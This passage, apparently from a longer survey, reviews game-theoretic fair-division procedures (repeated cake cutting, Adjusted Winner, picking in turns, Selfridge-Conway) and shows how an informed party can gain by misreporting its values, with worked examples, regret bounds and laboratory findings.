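*Non-Exploitable Protocols for Repeated Cake Cutting* (Tamuz, Vardi and Ziani, 2018) gives a two-day example in which the chooser gains from a single deceptive choice. The first cut, at 0.5, leaves the chooser almost indifferent between the pieces, and the chooser knows that the cutter will move the next cut by 0.1 towards whichever piece the chooser takes. If the chooser takes the right-hand piece, which it slightly prefers, it gets about 110 points over the two days. If it takes the left-hand piece, it gets 150, because the second cut then falls at 0.4 and everything the chooser wants lies to the right of that.

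The chooser gains nothing by hiding its values if the cutter can't fine-tune its cuts. In *Information Theoretic cutting of a cake*, Delgosha and Gohari study a repeated game with only two permitted cuts. The safe cut gives both parties 50 whatever their values are, and the risky cut makes two unequal pieces. Both parties know how likely each combination of values is. The cutter makes the risky cut as long as it has won at least as often as it has lost, and the chooser always takes the piece it prefers.

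Suppose the risky pieces are worth 70 and 30 to H, and both parties prefer the same one. If H takes it, A loses once and plays safe from then on, so H gets 70 + 50 + 50 = 170 over three rounds. If H takes the worse piece first to keep A gambling, H gets 30 + 70 + 70, which is also 170, so the deception gains H nothing. Delgosha and Gohari prove that the two strategies form an equilibrium if a single gamble is worth taking for every type of cutter and no cutter can be sure in advance whether the chooser wants the same piece.

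A chooser may even benefit when the cutter learns something. In one of their examples, each party cares only about cream or only about chocolate, and the two share the same taste two thirds of the time. A cutter that knows nothing halves both flavours, and each side gets 50. A cutter that knows the chooser's taste separates the flavours whenever the tastes differ, which raises each side's overall average to about 67. The single-cut search hurts H because A can keep adjusting the cut until H is almost indifferent.

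### More cuts make the chooser harder to learn

Brânzei and Phillips extend the analysis to cutters that may use several cuts and group the slices into two piles. This raises the amount A can get, but A then has more to learn about the other side's values. In the earlier cake that runs Y, X, Z, a second cut raises A's Stackelberg value from 62 to 80.

With one cut, A needs to find a single point. With two, each left cut has a matching right cut that leaves H indifferent, and A has to compare all these pairs to find the one it likes best. A can move the left cut in small steps and run a binary search for the right cut at each step. Smaller steps get closer to the best pair but take more rounds. The best compromise leaves A with regret of about √T, even against a predictable H.

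No cutter can do much better, because H's values may contain a small irregularity that A can detect only by cutting inside it. If the irregularity is about 1/√T of the cake wide, A has about √T places to look and loses a fixed amount on each failed attempt. If A doesn't look, it misses a gain of about 1/√T in each of T rounds. Either way, A's total loss is of the order of √T.

With three or more cuts, A can map H's entire valuation. It finds a small reference slice next to H's balanced cut, then offers piles arranged so that H's choice shows whether another slice is worth more or less than the reference. A repeats this until it has divided the cake into parts that H values about equally, then calculates the best cut.

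The following table gives the order of A's regret. It omits constants and, except in the last row, logarithmic factors that multiply a power of T. In the last column, H sometimes takes the worse piece but gives up no more than a fixed total over the whole series, and A knows that H behaves this way.

| Cuts A may use | H always takes the better piece | H gives up a fixed total |
|---|---|---|
| One | log T | √T |
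| Two | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Three or more (a fixed number) | √T | between T^(2/3) and T^(3/4) |
| Any pieces at all | at least T/(log T)² | at least T/(log T)² |

The last row covers a cutter that may divide the cake into any two sets of points. To prove the bound, Brânzei and Phillips split half of the cake into an infinite series of ever smaller pairs of slices. H values one slice in each pair three times as much as the other, and which slice that is varies from pair to pair like the toss of a coin. A gets one yes-or-no answer from each of H's choices, but there are infinitely many pairs to learn about. The bound applies to cutters that don't randomise. Whether A's average ever reaches the Stackelberg value in this game is an open question.

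A party that sees only choices can therefore learn simple preferences quickly but detailed ones slowly. This gives H only limited protection, because regret compares A with the best it could do using all its permitted cuts, and A can use fewer. On the Y, X, Z cake, A can make just one cut, run the quick search, and get nearly 62. H's detailed preferences protect only the further gain from 62 to 80, and if A uses two cuts, they protect it only temporarily.

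The growth rates also describe very long series. For 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and T/(log T)², with natural logarithms, is 118. The gap becomes large only at something like a trillion rounds, where the values are about a million and 1.3 billion. The worst case also requires a chooser whose tastes vary at every scale, down to the thinnest slices of the cake. People's tastes for land or computing time are probably smoother, which makes them easier to learn.

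### Holding both sides to half

H can take away all of A's gains by making choices that don't depend on its preferences. If H tosses a fair coin to decide which piece to take, each side gets each piece half the time, so both average 50 wherever A cuts. Brânzei and colleagues use this strategy for the version of the game in which H chooses before seeing the cut.

When H sees the cut before choosing, they also give a method that uses no randomness and works in every course of play. H mentally divides the cake into about √T intervals that it values equally. Whenever A cuts inside an interval, H takes the opposite piece, left or right, from the one it took the last time A cut in that interval.

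If H alternated between left and right over the whole cake, A would cut at the far left when H was due to take the left piece and at the far right when H was due to take the right one, and would keep everything. With separate counts, A can exploit its prediction only within one narrow interval.

Over 10,000 rounds of the worked example, this method guarantees H an average of at least 49 and limits A's average to about 53. Over 100 rounds, the guarantee falls to 40 and the limit rises to about 82, which is above the 70 A hoped for. The method is therefore of little use in a short series.

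More seriously, H itself gains nothing from the coin. Always taking the better piece guarantees H at least 50 in every round. Against an A that cuts at 0.3125, the coin lowers H's average from 50.9 to 50 and A's from 68.8 to 50. Against an honest A that cuts at 0.5, it lowers H's average from 64.3 to 50. H has to take the worse piece half the time because favouring the better piece would give A something to learn and exploit. The defence equalises the outcome by removing any average gain above 50, so it makes sense mainly if H cares about not falling behind A or wants to give A a reason to offer better cuts.

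H can aim for the second of these with a mixed rule, taking the better piece whenever that piece is worth at least 60 and otherwise tossing a coin. A's best cut is then at 0.44, which gives H 60 and A 56. If A keeps cutting at 0.3125, A averages 50 and H gets only 0.9 less per round than it would by taking the better piece.

The rule is risky because H doesn't know A's values and might demand too much. If H demanded 70, for example, A would do better with the coin. A might also hold out in the hope that H would relent, and until A gave in, H would get 50 instead of the 60 it demanded. But a person would only need to value two pieces to follow the rule, and A's intelligence would not help it predict the coin.

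H could also ask to be the cutter. Running a binary search doesn't take much intelligence, and if A always took the piece it preferred, H would learn A's balanced cut as easily as A learns H's. But a capable A would be more likely to choose consistently as if it had different values.

As cutter, H can in principle also hold A to half. Brânzei and colleagues adapt a method by the mathematician David Blackwell that tracks what many imaginary choosers with different tastes would have earned, and places each cut to push all their averages towards half. The upper limit they prove for the chooser's average falls so slowly that it stays above 100 points out of 100 until about 200 trillion rounds have passed, though the method may work sooner than the proof guarantees. When the goods are separate and divisible, H can halve each one instead.

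### Protocols that restrict the cutter

Tamuz and colleagues look for rules that protect the chooser, so that it doesn't have to protect itself. In their setting, one chooser faces a cutter each day, possibly a different one, and every cutter can see the earlier choices. If the chooser took the left half yesterday, a cutter that prefers the right half can offer the same cut today and be certain of getting the half it wants. They call a protocol non-exploitable if the cutter can never be certain which piece the chooser will take, even if the chooser always takes the piece it values more.

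Their main tool is the forced cut, which the protocol makes before the cutter's turn. The cutter then cuts each resulting segment once, and a fixed rule groups the slices into two piles. The cutter can still make the piles equal in its own valuation by halving every segment.

On the first day, the forced cut is at 0.5. In the worked example, an honest A adds cuts at 0.25 and 0.75, and H chooses between a pile containing the first and third quarters and a pile containing the second and fourth. H takes the first and third, which are worth 59.5 to H. The protocol then picks a stretch that H has received every time so far, such as the first quarter, and puts the next forced cut in the middle of it, at 0.125. From H's choices so far, A can't rule out that everything H wants lies within that stretch, in either of the two new piles.

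This adaptive version needs three cuts a day. If the protocol has to fix all its forced cuts in advance, no constant number per day is enough for a long series. With any constant number, two of the days will eventually have forced cuts so similar that A can offer a pile containing everything in a pile H took earlier, and H will certainly take it. The fixed protocol that Tamuz and colleagues propose uses 21 cuts a day for a ten-day series, or 210 in all, compared with 30 for the adaptive version.

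Land is easier because it has two dimensions. The protocol draws a north–south line in a different place each day, and the cutter draws one east–west line on each side of it. The chooser then picks one of the two diagonal pairs of plots. This method takes three cuts a day even when the north–south lines are fixed in advance, but each party gets two plots that touch only at a corner, if at all.

Under these protocols, H only has to take the pile it prefers, though comparing piles of many scattered slices takes some care. Whether H gains anything depends on the kind of cutter it faces. Tamuz and colleagues assume that cutters maximise their worst possible outcome. Such a cutter has reason to go back to equal piles whenever it is unsure which pile H will choose.

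An A that maximises its average has no such reason. On the first day, with the forced cut at 0.5, it can cut at 0.31 and 0.501. One pile is then the first 31% of the cake plus a sliver one thousandth as long as the cake, and the other is everything else. A can't rule out that H cares only about the sliver, but it would be right to bet against it. By placing one of its cuts next to the forced cut, A can imitate almost any single cut on any day and run the binary search nearly unchanged. Under the adaptive protocol, A can therefore still learn most of what it could before, though without certainty, unless H's value really might be concentrated in a sliver.

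All the bounds on learning also assume that A knows nothing about H except its choices. An A that has read H's messages or studied similar people can skip much of the search. This saves only a few rounds if A makes one cut, but may save thousands if it makes many. Prior knowledge also makes it harder for H to pose as a different chooser, because A may know enough to detect the pretence. The coin and the alternating method work just as well against an A that knows H's valuation exactly, since under either one that knowledge can change the average only slightly.

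## Misreporting in other fair procedures: Adjusted Winner, taking turns and Selfridge-Conway

In cut-and-choose, only the cutter can use what it knows about the other side. In procedures that give both parties the same role, an informed party can still gain, often by claiming to want roughly what the other side wants.

### Adjusted Winner

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed Adjusted Winner for two parties and several divisible goods. Aziz and colleagues list divorces, border conflicts and water disputes among its proposed uses. Each party privately spreads 100 points over the goods, and a mediator then works in two phases:

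1. The mediator gives each good to the party that put more points on it.
2. The party that is now ahead on points passes goods to the other until their totals are equal. It starts with the good for which the ratio of its own points to the other party's is lowest. The last good to move may have to be split.

In the running example, honest reports give X to H and Z to A in the first phase. Y is tied at 30 points, so suppose it goes to A. A then has 80 points and H has 50. The ratio of A's points to H's is 1 for Y and 2.5 for Z, so A transfers Y first. Giving H half of Y brings both sides to 65 points.

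Now suppose A knows that H will report 50, 30 and 20, and reports 49, 30.5 and 20.5. H wins X by a point, and A wins Y and Z by half a point each. By their reports, A has 51 points and H has 50, so A hands over only about a sixtieth of Y to H. By their true valuations, A ends up with 79.5 points and H with 50.5.

The lie works because it makes A seem to get little out of Z. A truthful report puts 50 points on Z, which counts heavily against A when the mediator evens out the totals. If A reports only 20.5, it still wins Z and appears to need nearly all of Y as well. A can also tell a lie half as large by reporting values midway between its own and H's.

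| A's report for X, Y and Z | H's true share | A's true share |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 50 (honest) | 65 | 65 |
| 35, 30, 35 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| 49, 30.5, 20.5 | 50.5 | 79.5 |

The smaller lie is also much safer. If H's values turned out to be 45, 33 and 22, A would win X but lose most of Z by reporting 49, 30.5 and 20.5, and would end up with 27 points. By reporting 35, 30 and 35, A would still get about 70, compared with 63 for reporting honestly.

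### Why copying works in any envy-free procedure for two

The near-copy does not depend on the details of Adjusted Winner. In any two-party procedure that hands out everything and is always envy-free according to the reports, H gets at least 50 if it reports its true valuation v, whatever A reports.

If A also reports H's valuation v, A's share must also be worth at least 50 under v. The two shares add up to 100, so H gets exactly 50. If A's report differs from v by a total of ε points across all the goods, H gets at most 50 + ε.

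Therefore, no procedure of this kind can guarantee an honest party more than half. Anything H gets above 50 depends on A's report. A can get at most the value to A of the best division that leaves H with 50. In the running example that is 80, the same as A's Stackelberg value in cut-and-choose.

Copying fixes H's share, but A's share still depends on which half A receives. If the rule is to halve every good, A gets 50 points whatever it reports. If A copies H exactly in Adjusted Winner, every good is tied and the tie-breaking rule determines who gets what. A rule that gave X to A and the rest to H would leave A with 20 points. By reporting values slightly different from H's, A can put the goods in any order it likes. A then faces the same problem as an informed cutter, which is to find the share worth most to A among those that H values at half the total.

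If A's report stays fixed, H can gain almost nothing by lying in return, because Aziz and colleagues show that an honest party facing a near-copy of its own values is already within ε of the best it can do. To do better, H would have had to copy A's values while A reported honestly, and then H would have got about 80 and A about 50. If each copies the other at the same time, A gets X, H gets Z, they split Y, and both end up with 35. The guarantee of half doesn't protect either of them, because neither reported honestly.

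### Adjusted Winner when both sides are strategic

To work out what two informed parties should do, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of reports where neither party can gain by changing only its own. Aziz and colleagues found that Adjusted Winner doesn't always have one if it breaks ties in a fixed order, such as alphabetically.

In one example there are two goods, and both parties prefer the same one, but one prefers it more strongly. If their reports differ, one party can gain by moving its report closer to the other's. If the reports are identical, the tie-breaking rule decides who gets what, and one party can gain by moving its report slightly away. So no pair of reports is an equilibrium. Restricting reports to whole points doesn't solve the problem. With four goods and seven points to distribute, a computer check of all possible reports found no equilibrium for valuations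 of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 1, 1.

Approximate equilibria always exist, though. For any ε > 0, there are reports from which neither party can gain more than ε by deviating. In one such equilibrium, H is honest and A nearly copies H, which gives H about 50 and A about 80 in the running example. In another, the roles and payoffs are reversed. The theory does not determine which will occur, but if only A knows the other side's values, it will be the first.

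Exact equilibria exist if one party may order the tied goods to suit itself. Aziz and colleagues prove that every such equilibrium is envy-free and Pareto efficient by the true valuations, and that the two shares are together worth at least three quarters of what they would be under honest reporting. The bound holds because honest reporting gives both parties the same value, V, and an efficient division can't be worse than V for both, so at least one gets V or more. The other gets at least 50, which is at least half of V because V is at most 100. Together they get at least 1.5V, compared with 2V under honest reporting.

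Misreporting can reduce the total value by nearly a quarter. Suppose H values two goods at 99 and 1, and A values them at 1 and 99. If both report honestly, each gets its favourite and the total is 198. If A reports H's values as its own, A gets all of its own favourite and nearly half of H's, which is almost worthless to A. H drops from 99 to 50, A gains about half a point, and the total falls to about 149.5.

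Lying can also raise the total slightly. Suppose one party values two goods at 50 each and the other values them at 60 and 40. Under honest reports, the second party has to give up an eleventh of the good it prefers to equalise the points, and the shares add up to 109.1. If it reports 50 and 50 instead, it can keep all of that good, and the total is 110. Because the honest outcome doesn't always have the highest total, the three-quarters bound doesn't apply to the best possible total. Envy-freeness guarantees only half of the best possible total.

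We can infer little about H in particular from any of these bounds. In the running example, A's lie wastes nothing and moves 15 points from H to A.

### Taking turns

Adjusted Winner may have to split a good. When the goods can't be split, the simplest procedure is to take turns choosing them. An honest party takes its favourite of the remaining goods each time. Suppose there are four indivisible goods and the order is A, H, A, H.

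| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to A | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Worth to H | 20 | 40 | 30 | 10 |

If both are honest, A takes *a*, H takes *b*, A takes *c* and H is left with *d*. A has 60 and H has 50. But A can see that H ranks *a* only third, so *a* will still be there on A's second turn. If A takes *b* first, H takes *c*, A takes *a*, and H again gets *d*. A now has 70 and H has 40.

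A ends up with the two goods it would have taken if it had picked twice before H's first pick. Under that order, A would have had no reason to lie. According to *Competitive Equilibrium For Almost All Incomes* (2017), honesty is a dominant strategy when each party picks only once, but there is usually no dominant strategy when parties pick more than once.

The example also shows that H is no longer guaranteed half, and A's lie isn't the only reason. If H had valued the goods exactly as A does, honest play would have given A 60 and H 40, because the goods can't be split to make up for the advantage of going first.

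H still has a weaker guarantee, called envy-freeness up to one good. H may envy A, but the envy disappears if one good is removed from A's share. Whenever H picks, the good that A picks next is still available, so H values its own pick at least as much as A's next one. This leaves only A's first pick unmatched, and removing it is enough to end any envy. In the example, A's share of *a* and *b* is worth 60 to H, against 40 for H's own share. Without *b*, A's share would be worth only 20 to H.

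H therefore gets at least half of what remains after A's first pick. If A takes a good worth 40 points to H, H is sure of 30, but if A takes one worth 90, H is sure of only 5. With a hundred goods worth at most 2 points each to H, going second lowers the guarantee only from 50 to 49.

An honest party that picks first gets at least half the total value, by its own valuation, because each of its picks is worth at least as much to it as the other side's pick in the same round. *Allocating Indivisible Goods to Strategic Agents* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2021) states both guarantees, which hold whatever the others do. In the example, if H goes first and both are honest, H takes *b* and *c* and gets 70, while A gets 50. A can't improve on that by lying. H would therefore get 30 points more by going first than by letting an informed A go first.

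Reversing the order in the second round, to A, H, H, A, also helps H here. A can then get at most 50, which it gets by being honest, and H gets 70. But this order isn't strategyproof either. If H had ranked *a* last, A could have taken *b* first and still got *a* at the end.

### How much a picker can gain, and what H can do about it

Xiao and Ling (2019), in *Algorithms for Manipulating Sequential Allocation*, prove that an honest picker always gets at least half of what its best lie would bring. Lying can therefore at most double a party's share. In the example it raises A's share by a sixth, from 60 to 70. (Finding the best lie is easy with two parties, but *Complexity of Manipulating Sequential Allocation* (2016) shows that it is NP-complete in general.)

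*Fair and Almost Truthful Mechanisms for Additive Valuations and Beyond* (Tao and Yang, 2023) shows that if a mechanism for indivisible goods is always envy-free up to one good according to the reports, a party can sometimes raise its share by a factor of 1.5, or arbitrarily close to that, by lying. The proof uses only two parties and seven goods. Taking turns has a worst-case factor of 2, so a better rule may exist, but no rule that is fair in this sense can reduce the possible gain from lying to almost nothing.

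H might also learn A's ranking and plan ahead. In *How to make the most of a shared meal*, Levine and Stange (2011) explain a strategy that Kohler and Chandrasekaran discovered in 1971 for two diners who share a plate and know each other's tastes. Each diner can leave the morsel the other likes least until their own last turn, since there is no need to hurry to take it. The diners can then plan the rest of the meal by working backwards from there.

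In the example H moves last, so its last pick is A's least favourite good, *d*. Of the remaining three, H likes *a* least, so *a* is A's last pick. Of *b* and *c*, A likes *c* less, so H takes *c* and A starts with *b*. The outcome is the same as before, 70 for A and 40 for H. Once A has taken *b*, H can't do better than its honest picks.

With other tastes, planning ahead would help H. Suppose H values *d* at 40, *b* at 30, *c* at 20 and *a* at 10, and A takes *a* first. An honest H takes *d*, A takes *b*, and H gets *c*, for a total of 60. If H takes *b* instead, A takes *c* and leaves *d*, which A wants least. H then gets *d* and ends with 70, while A has 60.

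Levine and Stange prove that if one diner follows the crossout strategy, the other can do no better than to follow it too, even with unlimited computing power. They describe such an equilibrium as a way to "hold the line against a smarter opponent". To follow the strategy, H only has to sort two lists, but it must also know how A ranks the goods. A might conceal its ranking, and H would then base its choices on the wrong one.

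If both parties submit rankings in advance and play an equilibrium, the outcome is still envy-free up to one good by their true values. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues claimed in 2021 that this holds for any number of parties, but *Revisiting the Fairness of Pure Nash Equilibria of Round-Robin* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can fail for three.

In the counterexample, one of three parties gets three goods it values at 5 each, while another gets three goods that the first party values at 8 each. Even with one of those removed, the first party values the other's goods at 16 and its own at 15. No ranking would get it more than 15, so it has no reason to change its report. An honest ranking would also have given it 15, and it would then not have envied anyone by more than one good. The correction doesn't affect the guarantee for an honest picker, which holds for any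 number of parties and whatever the others do.

### Selfridge-Conway for three parties

With three parties, envy-freeness is harder to achieve even when the goods are divisible. John Selfridge found a procedure for dividing a cake without envy in 1960, and John Conway later found it independently. It works as follows:

1. The first party cuts the cake into three pieces that it values equally.
2. The second party trims its favourite piece until it is worth the same as its second favourite, and sets the trimmings aside.
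3. The third party picks a piece. The second party picks next, and must take the trimmed piece if it is still there. The first party gets the remaining piece.
4. Of the second and third parties, the one without the trimmed piece cuts the trimmings into three parts that it values equally. The holder of the trimmed piece picks one, then the first party picks, and the party that cut them gets the last.

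An honest first cutter always gets an untrimmed piece, which it values at a third of the cake. It can't envy whoever gets the trimmed piece, because that piece and all the trimmings together make up just one of the original thirds. It can't envy the remaining party either, because it picks from the trimmings before that party does.

Kyropoulou and colleagues give an example in which the first cutter does better by giving up this protection. The cake has six parts, ε is a very small number, and the other two parties have the same tastes and play honestly.

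| Part of the cake | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the first cutter | 0 | 1/3 | ε | 1/3 − ε | ε | 1/3 − ε |
| Worth to each of the others | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

An honest cutter puts parts 1 and 2 in one piece, 3 and 4 in another, and 5 and 6 in the last. All three parties value these pieces equally, so nobody trims anything and each party gets 1/3.

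Suppose the cutter instead makes parts 1 to 4 one large piece and leaves parts 5 and 6 separate. The second party values the large piece at 2/3 and part 5 at 1/3, so it trims off parts 1 and 2. The other two then take part 5 and the trimmed piece, and the cutter gets part 6, which is worth almost 1/3 to it and nothing to them. When the trimmings are divided into three, the cutter values the portions at 0, 1/9 and 2/9. Even if the holder of the trimmed piece takes the portion the cutter values at 2/9, the cutter gets 1/9, which brings its total to 4/9 − ε.

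The cutter now envies the holder of the trimmed piece, whose share it values at 5/9, but it has accepted that envy in return for a larger share. The lie doesn't hurt the others, because each has a piece worth 1/3 and a portion of the trimmings worth 1/9, which also adds up to 4/9. The honest cut had given them parts of the cake that only the cutter wanted, and the false cut happens to correct this.

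An honest party in any of the three roles envies no one and gets at least a third of the cake by its own valuation, whatever the others do. A liar can gain much more than in this example. Kyropoulou and colleagues show that, for some valuations, a party that would get only a third by being honest can get nearly the whole cake, by its own valuation, if it lies.

Copying H's values is less effective against H when there are three parties. If only A copies H, an envy-free division must give H and A shares that H values equally, but the third party may get things that H hardly wants, which could leave H with well over a third by its own values. Both of the others would have to copy H's values to hold it to exactly a third.

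People manipulated the procedure despite its complexity. In the laboratory study by Kyropoulou and colleagues, participants played the first cutter, for whom an honest cut was worth 40 of 120 points. They averaged 44 points before they saw the opponents' valuations and 49 afterwards, when more than 55% of them manipulated the procedure successfully.

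## Protections that rely on the other side's ignorance or limits

A lie that depends on knowing the other side's values can backfire if that knowledge is wrong. Researchers have therefore proposed standards weaker than strategyproofness, which accept a procedure if lying is risky or if a profitable lie is hard to recognise. Others have hoped that the best lie would be too hard to compute, or that people would not find it. These protections can work against an uninformed or careless opponent, but most fail once A can predict H's report.

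### Three weaker kinds of truthfulness

As before, v is a party's true valuation, v′ is a misreport, r is the other side's report, and M(v, r) is the share the party receives. Strategyproofness compares the lie with the truth separately for every r, while the weaker standards compare them over the whole range of possible reports at once.

Steven Brams, Michael Jones and Christian Klamler proposed what later authors call maximin strategyproofness. It requires that no lie has a better worst case than honesty:

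min over r of v(M(v′, r)) ≤ min over r of v(M(v, r)).

Troyan and Morrill (2020), in *Obvious manipulations*, add the same condition for the best case:

max over r of v(M(v′, r)) ≤ max over r of v(M(v, r)).

A lie that can benefit the liar is an obvious manipulation if its best possible outcome is better than the best from telling the truth, or if its worst is better than the worst from telling the truth. A procedure that allows no obvious manipulations is called non-obviously manipulable. The definition assumes that even someone who doesn't understand the details of a procedure can compare its best and worst outcomes.

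Bu and colleagues call a procedure risk-averse truthful if every lie v′ that can do better than honesty does strictly worse for some r. Their stronger version requires the procedure to be proportional and every such lie to risk leaving the liar with less than a proportional share, which is 50 points here.

Suppose A cuts in the running example and considers the false cut that puts X in one pile and Y and Z in the other.

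| A's cut | Worst case for A | Best case for A | If A knows that H will take X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z against X and Y (honest) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| X against Y and Z (misreport) | 20 | 80 | 80 |

If A knows nothing about H, the false cut might leave A with only 20. Any other false cut carries a similar risk, so cut-and-choose is maximin strategyproof and risk-averse truthful, even in the stronger sense. But it is obviously manipulable, because the false cut raises the best case from 50 to 80.

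Once A knows H's report, only one r is possible, so the worst case and the best case are the same. Both inequalities then become v(M(v′, r)) ≤ v(M(v, r)), which is the strategyproofness condition for that r. Risk-averse truthfulness reduces to the same condition, because A can rule out the reports that would have made the lie harmful. Cut-and-choose fails this condition because A gets a value of 80 by lying and 50 by reporting truthfully.

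A may make the false cut even if it isn't certain that H will take X. Bu and colleagues assume that a party avoids any lie that might leave it worse off, but an A that cares about its average result will accept some risk. By the earlier formula for an uncertain cutter, the false cut brings A more than 50 on average whenever A thinks H is more likely than not to take X.

### A procedure with no obvious lie

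*Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* (Ortega and Segal-Halevi, 2019) shows that the leftmost-leaves procedure is proportional and has no obvious manipulation. With two parties, each marks its balanced cut without seeing the other's mark. The party whose mark is further left takes everything up to that mark, and the other gets the rest.

An honest party gets at least 50. In the best case it gets nearly everything, because the other party might mark a point very close to the left end. Lying can't improve either the best case or the worst case. A party that marks too far left may get a piece worth less than 50, and if it marks too far right, the other party may get more than half.

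Now suppose the goods lie in the order Z, Y, X. A's balanced cut is at 1/3, where Z ends, and H's is at 2/3, where Y ends. If both are honest, A gets Z, worth 50 to A, and H gets Y and X, worth 80 to H. If A knows where H will mark, it marks just to the left of H's mark and gets Z and nearly all of Y. A's share is then worth almost 80 to A, and H's is worth just over 50 to H.

In some closely related procedures, A learns what it needs from the procedure itself. In the moving-knife version, a knife moves from left to right until one party calls stop and takes the piece to the left of the knife. Honest parties get the same pieces as in leftmost leaves. But if the knife reaches A's balanced cut and H hasn't called, A knows that H's mark is further right. A gets exactly 50 by calling at once and could get much more by waiting, so Ortega and Segal-Halevi classify the moving knife as obviously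 manipulable.

The last-diminisher procedure reveals even more. H marks a piece at the left end, and A may claim it by trimming it. If H has honestly marked 2/3, an honest A trims the piece to 1/3 and gets 50. A can instead get nearly 80, without risk, by trimming off only a sliver.

Maximin strategyproofness is easy to satisfy. Ortega and Segal-Halevi prove that any mechanism has this property if it asks for full valuations and always returns a proportional division. With two parties, this follows from the earlier argument about copying. If H happens to report A's true valuation, a lying A gets at most 50, which A is guaranteed by reporting honestly.

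They use this result to show that another mechanism has no obvious manipulation when dividing a cake. This mechanism chooses the division that maximises the product of the parties' reported values, which is envy-free and Pareto efficient according to those reports. In the running example, honest reports give each side 65. But if A reports 49, 30.5 and 20.5 for X, Y and Z, close to H's 50, 30 and 20, the mechanism gives H little more than X. A ends up with 79.9 points and H with 50.1, so the absence of an obvious manipulation hardly limits what an informed A can take.

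### How much the liar has to know

In *It's Not All Black and White*, Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025) define a mechanism's "RAT-degree" as the smallest number of other parties whose reports someone must know to find a lie that might help them and cannot hurt them. If no amount of knowledge is enough, the mechanism is strategyproof and its degree equals the number of parties, n.

With two parties, a risk-averse truthful mechanism that isn't strategyproof must have a degree of 1, because A needs to know only the report of H, the only other party, to manipulate safely. With more parties, the degree varies between procedures. When parties take turns picking goods, knowing one other person's report can be enough, however many people take part, although the example proving this relies on a picker who values two goods exactly equally.

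Hartman and colleagues also construct a cake-cutting mechanism that is proportional and Pareto efficient and has a degree of n − 1. It uses certain binary digits in the reports to decide whom to favour, then gives that party as much as proportionality allows. Any change in A's report might make A lose the favoured position, depending on digits in reports that A hasn't seen. With ten parties, A would have to know all nine other reports to be sure that a lie was safe.

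The digits give H little protection when only two parties take part. Suppose A again reports 49, 30.5 and 20.5. If the mechanism favours A, A gets Y and Z, which are truly worth 80 points to A. If it favours H, it must still leave A with half the total value according to A's false report, so H gets X and only about a thirtieth of Y, and A keeps 79 points. A can secure at least 79 without knowing whom the mechanism will favour, whereas an honest A would get either 80 or 50.

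Another approach is to make a mechanism Bayesian incentive compatible, as *Getting More by Knowing Less* (2023) does for fair division. Honesty then gives each party its best average result, provided it knows only how likely the others' possible valuations are and expects them to be honest. If A has specific information about H, it may do better by lying. Bu and colleagues see a more basic difficulty for cakes, since there is no natural way to say how likely each possible valuation is.

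### Is the best lie hard to compute?

Finding the best lie when parties take turns is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. *Complexity of Manipulating Sequential Allocation* points out that the same difficulty extends to the many allocation rules built on taking turns.

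But the problem is hard only when the number of parties can grow without limit. For m goods and n parties, Xiao and Ling give an algorithm that finds the best lie in at most about (m + 1)^(n + 4) steps. With two parties and 20 goods, that is about 86 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

Their algorithm, like A's lie in the earlier example with four goods, relies on the fact that a picker can safely wait to take a good until someone else is about to take it.

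*Parameterized Complexity of Manipulating Sequential Allocation* (2019) lists other easy cases. With two parties, the best lie is easy to find even if the order of turns in each round is random. If both parties plan ahead, a computer can find the equilibrium in time proportional to the number of goods. With more parties, it is still easy to check whether some lie would help a picker whatever its exact values are.

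For ten parties and 20 goods, the formula for Xiao and Ling's algorithm gives about 3 × 10^18 steps. But if everyone picks twice, A can try every ordered pair of goods in 380 simulated runs. NP-completeness implies that some large cases are probably very hard, but A's case may still be easy, and A may be satisfied with a good lie that isn't the best one.

Cut-and-choose and Adjusted Winner offer even less of an obstacle. If A knows H's values, it only has to apply the ratio rule.

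### How well people exploit what they know

People often fail to think of lies that a simple algorithm would find. Kyropoulou and colleagues ran their laboratory experiment at the University of Essex in July 2018 with 136 participants, mostly undergraduates. Because of technical problems, only 133 participants had usable records of their cuts and only 131 had usable questionnaires. The participants did not know that their opponents were computer programs that always played honestly.

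Each cake was a line of 600 pixels, of which 120 were worth one point each to the participant. Participants saw on-screen advice on how to cut honestly and a note that a different cut might bring them more or fewer points. The experimenters paid them for the points they earned in two randomly drawn rounds.

In cut-and-choose, where the participants always cut, honest play was worth 60 points. They averaged 77 over the first five rounds, when they could learn only from the opponent's choices, and 87 over the last two, after the experimenters revealed its values. Their average rose 14 points before the values were revealed, from 68 in the first round to 82 in the fifth, and reached 89 in the seventh.

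Participants could have done much better. Everything they wanted lay to the left of pixel 431, and the opponent preferred the right-hand piece as long as the cut was to the left of pixel 480, so any cut from pixel 430 to pixel 479 would have earned all 120 points. A binary search that began in the middle, at pixel 300, would have earned 90 points in the first round and 120 in the second, when it cut at pixel 450.

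The self-defeating lies mentioned earlier were common even in cut-and-choose, where only 32 of the 133 participants avoided them altogether. Only 23 did in a symmetric version, where both parties mark a balanced cut, the cake is cut halfway between the marks, and each party gets the piece containing its own mark.

The symmetric version would give H and A 65 points each in the running example if both were honest. With the goods again in the order Z, Y, X, an informed A could get nearly 80 by placing its mark just to the left of H's. In the laboratory, where honesty was worth 90 points, participants averaged 81 in the first round because many of their lies backfired, but they averaged 91 by the fifth.

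Knowledge didn't help people in every procedure. In leftmost leaves with two opponents, people averaged 48 points before they saw their opponents' values and 45 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ortega and Segal-Halevi compared the procedures and found that people played honestly in 44% of cases without an obvious manipulation and 31% of cases with one. They take this as evidence that people are less likely to lie when there is no obvious way to manipulate the procedure.

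Two facts cast doubt on that explanation. Participants were about as honest in Selfridge-Conway, which has an obvious manipulation, as in the procedures without one. The laboratory version of leftmost leaves also differed from the one in the theorem. It advised participants to mark a piece worth a third of the whole cake at every stage, even after one of the three parties had left. If a participant valued that party's piece at less than a third, marking half of the remainder would have guaranteed the participant more than following the advice. Ortega and Segal-Halevi themselves show that this variant is obviously manipulable.

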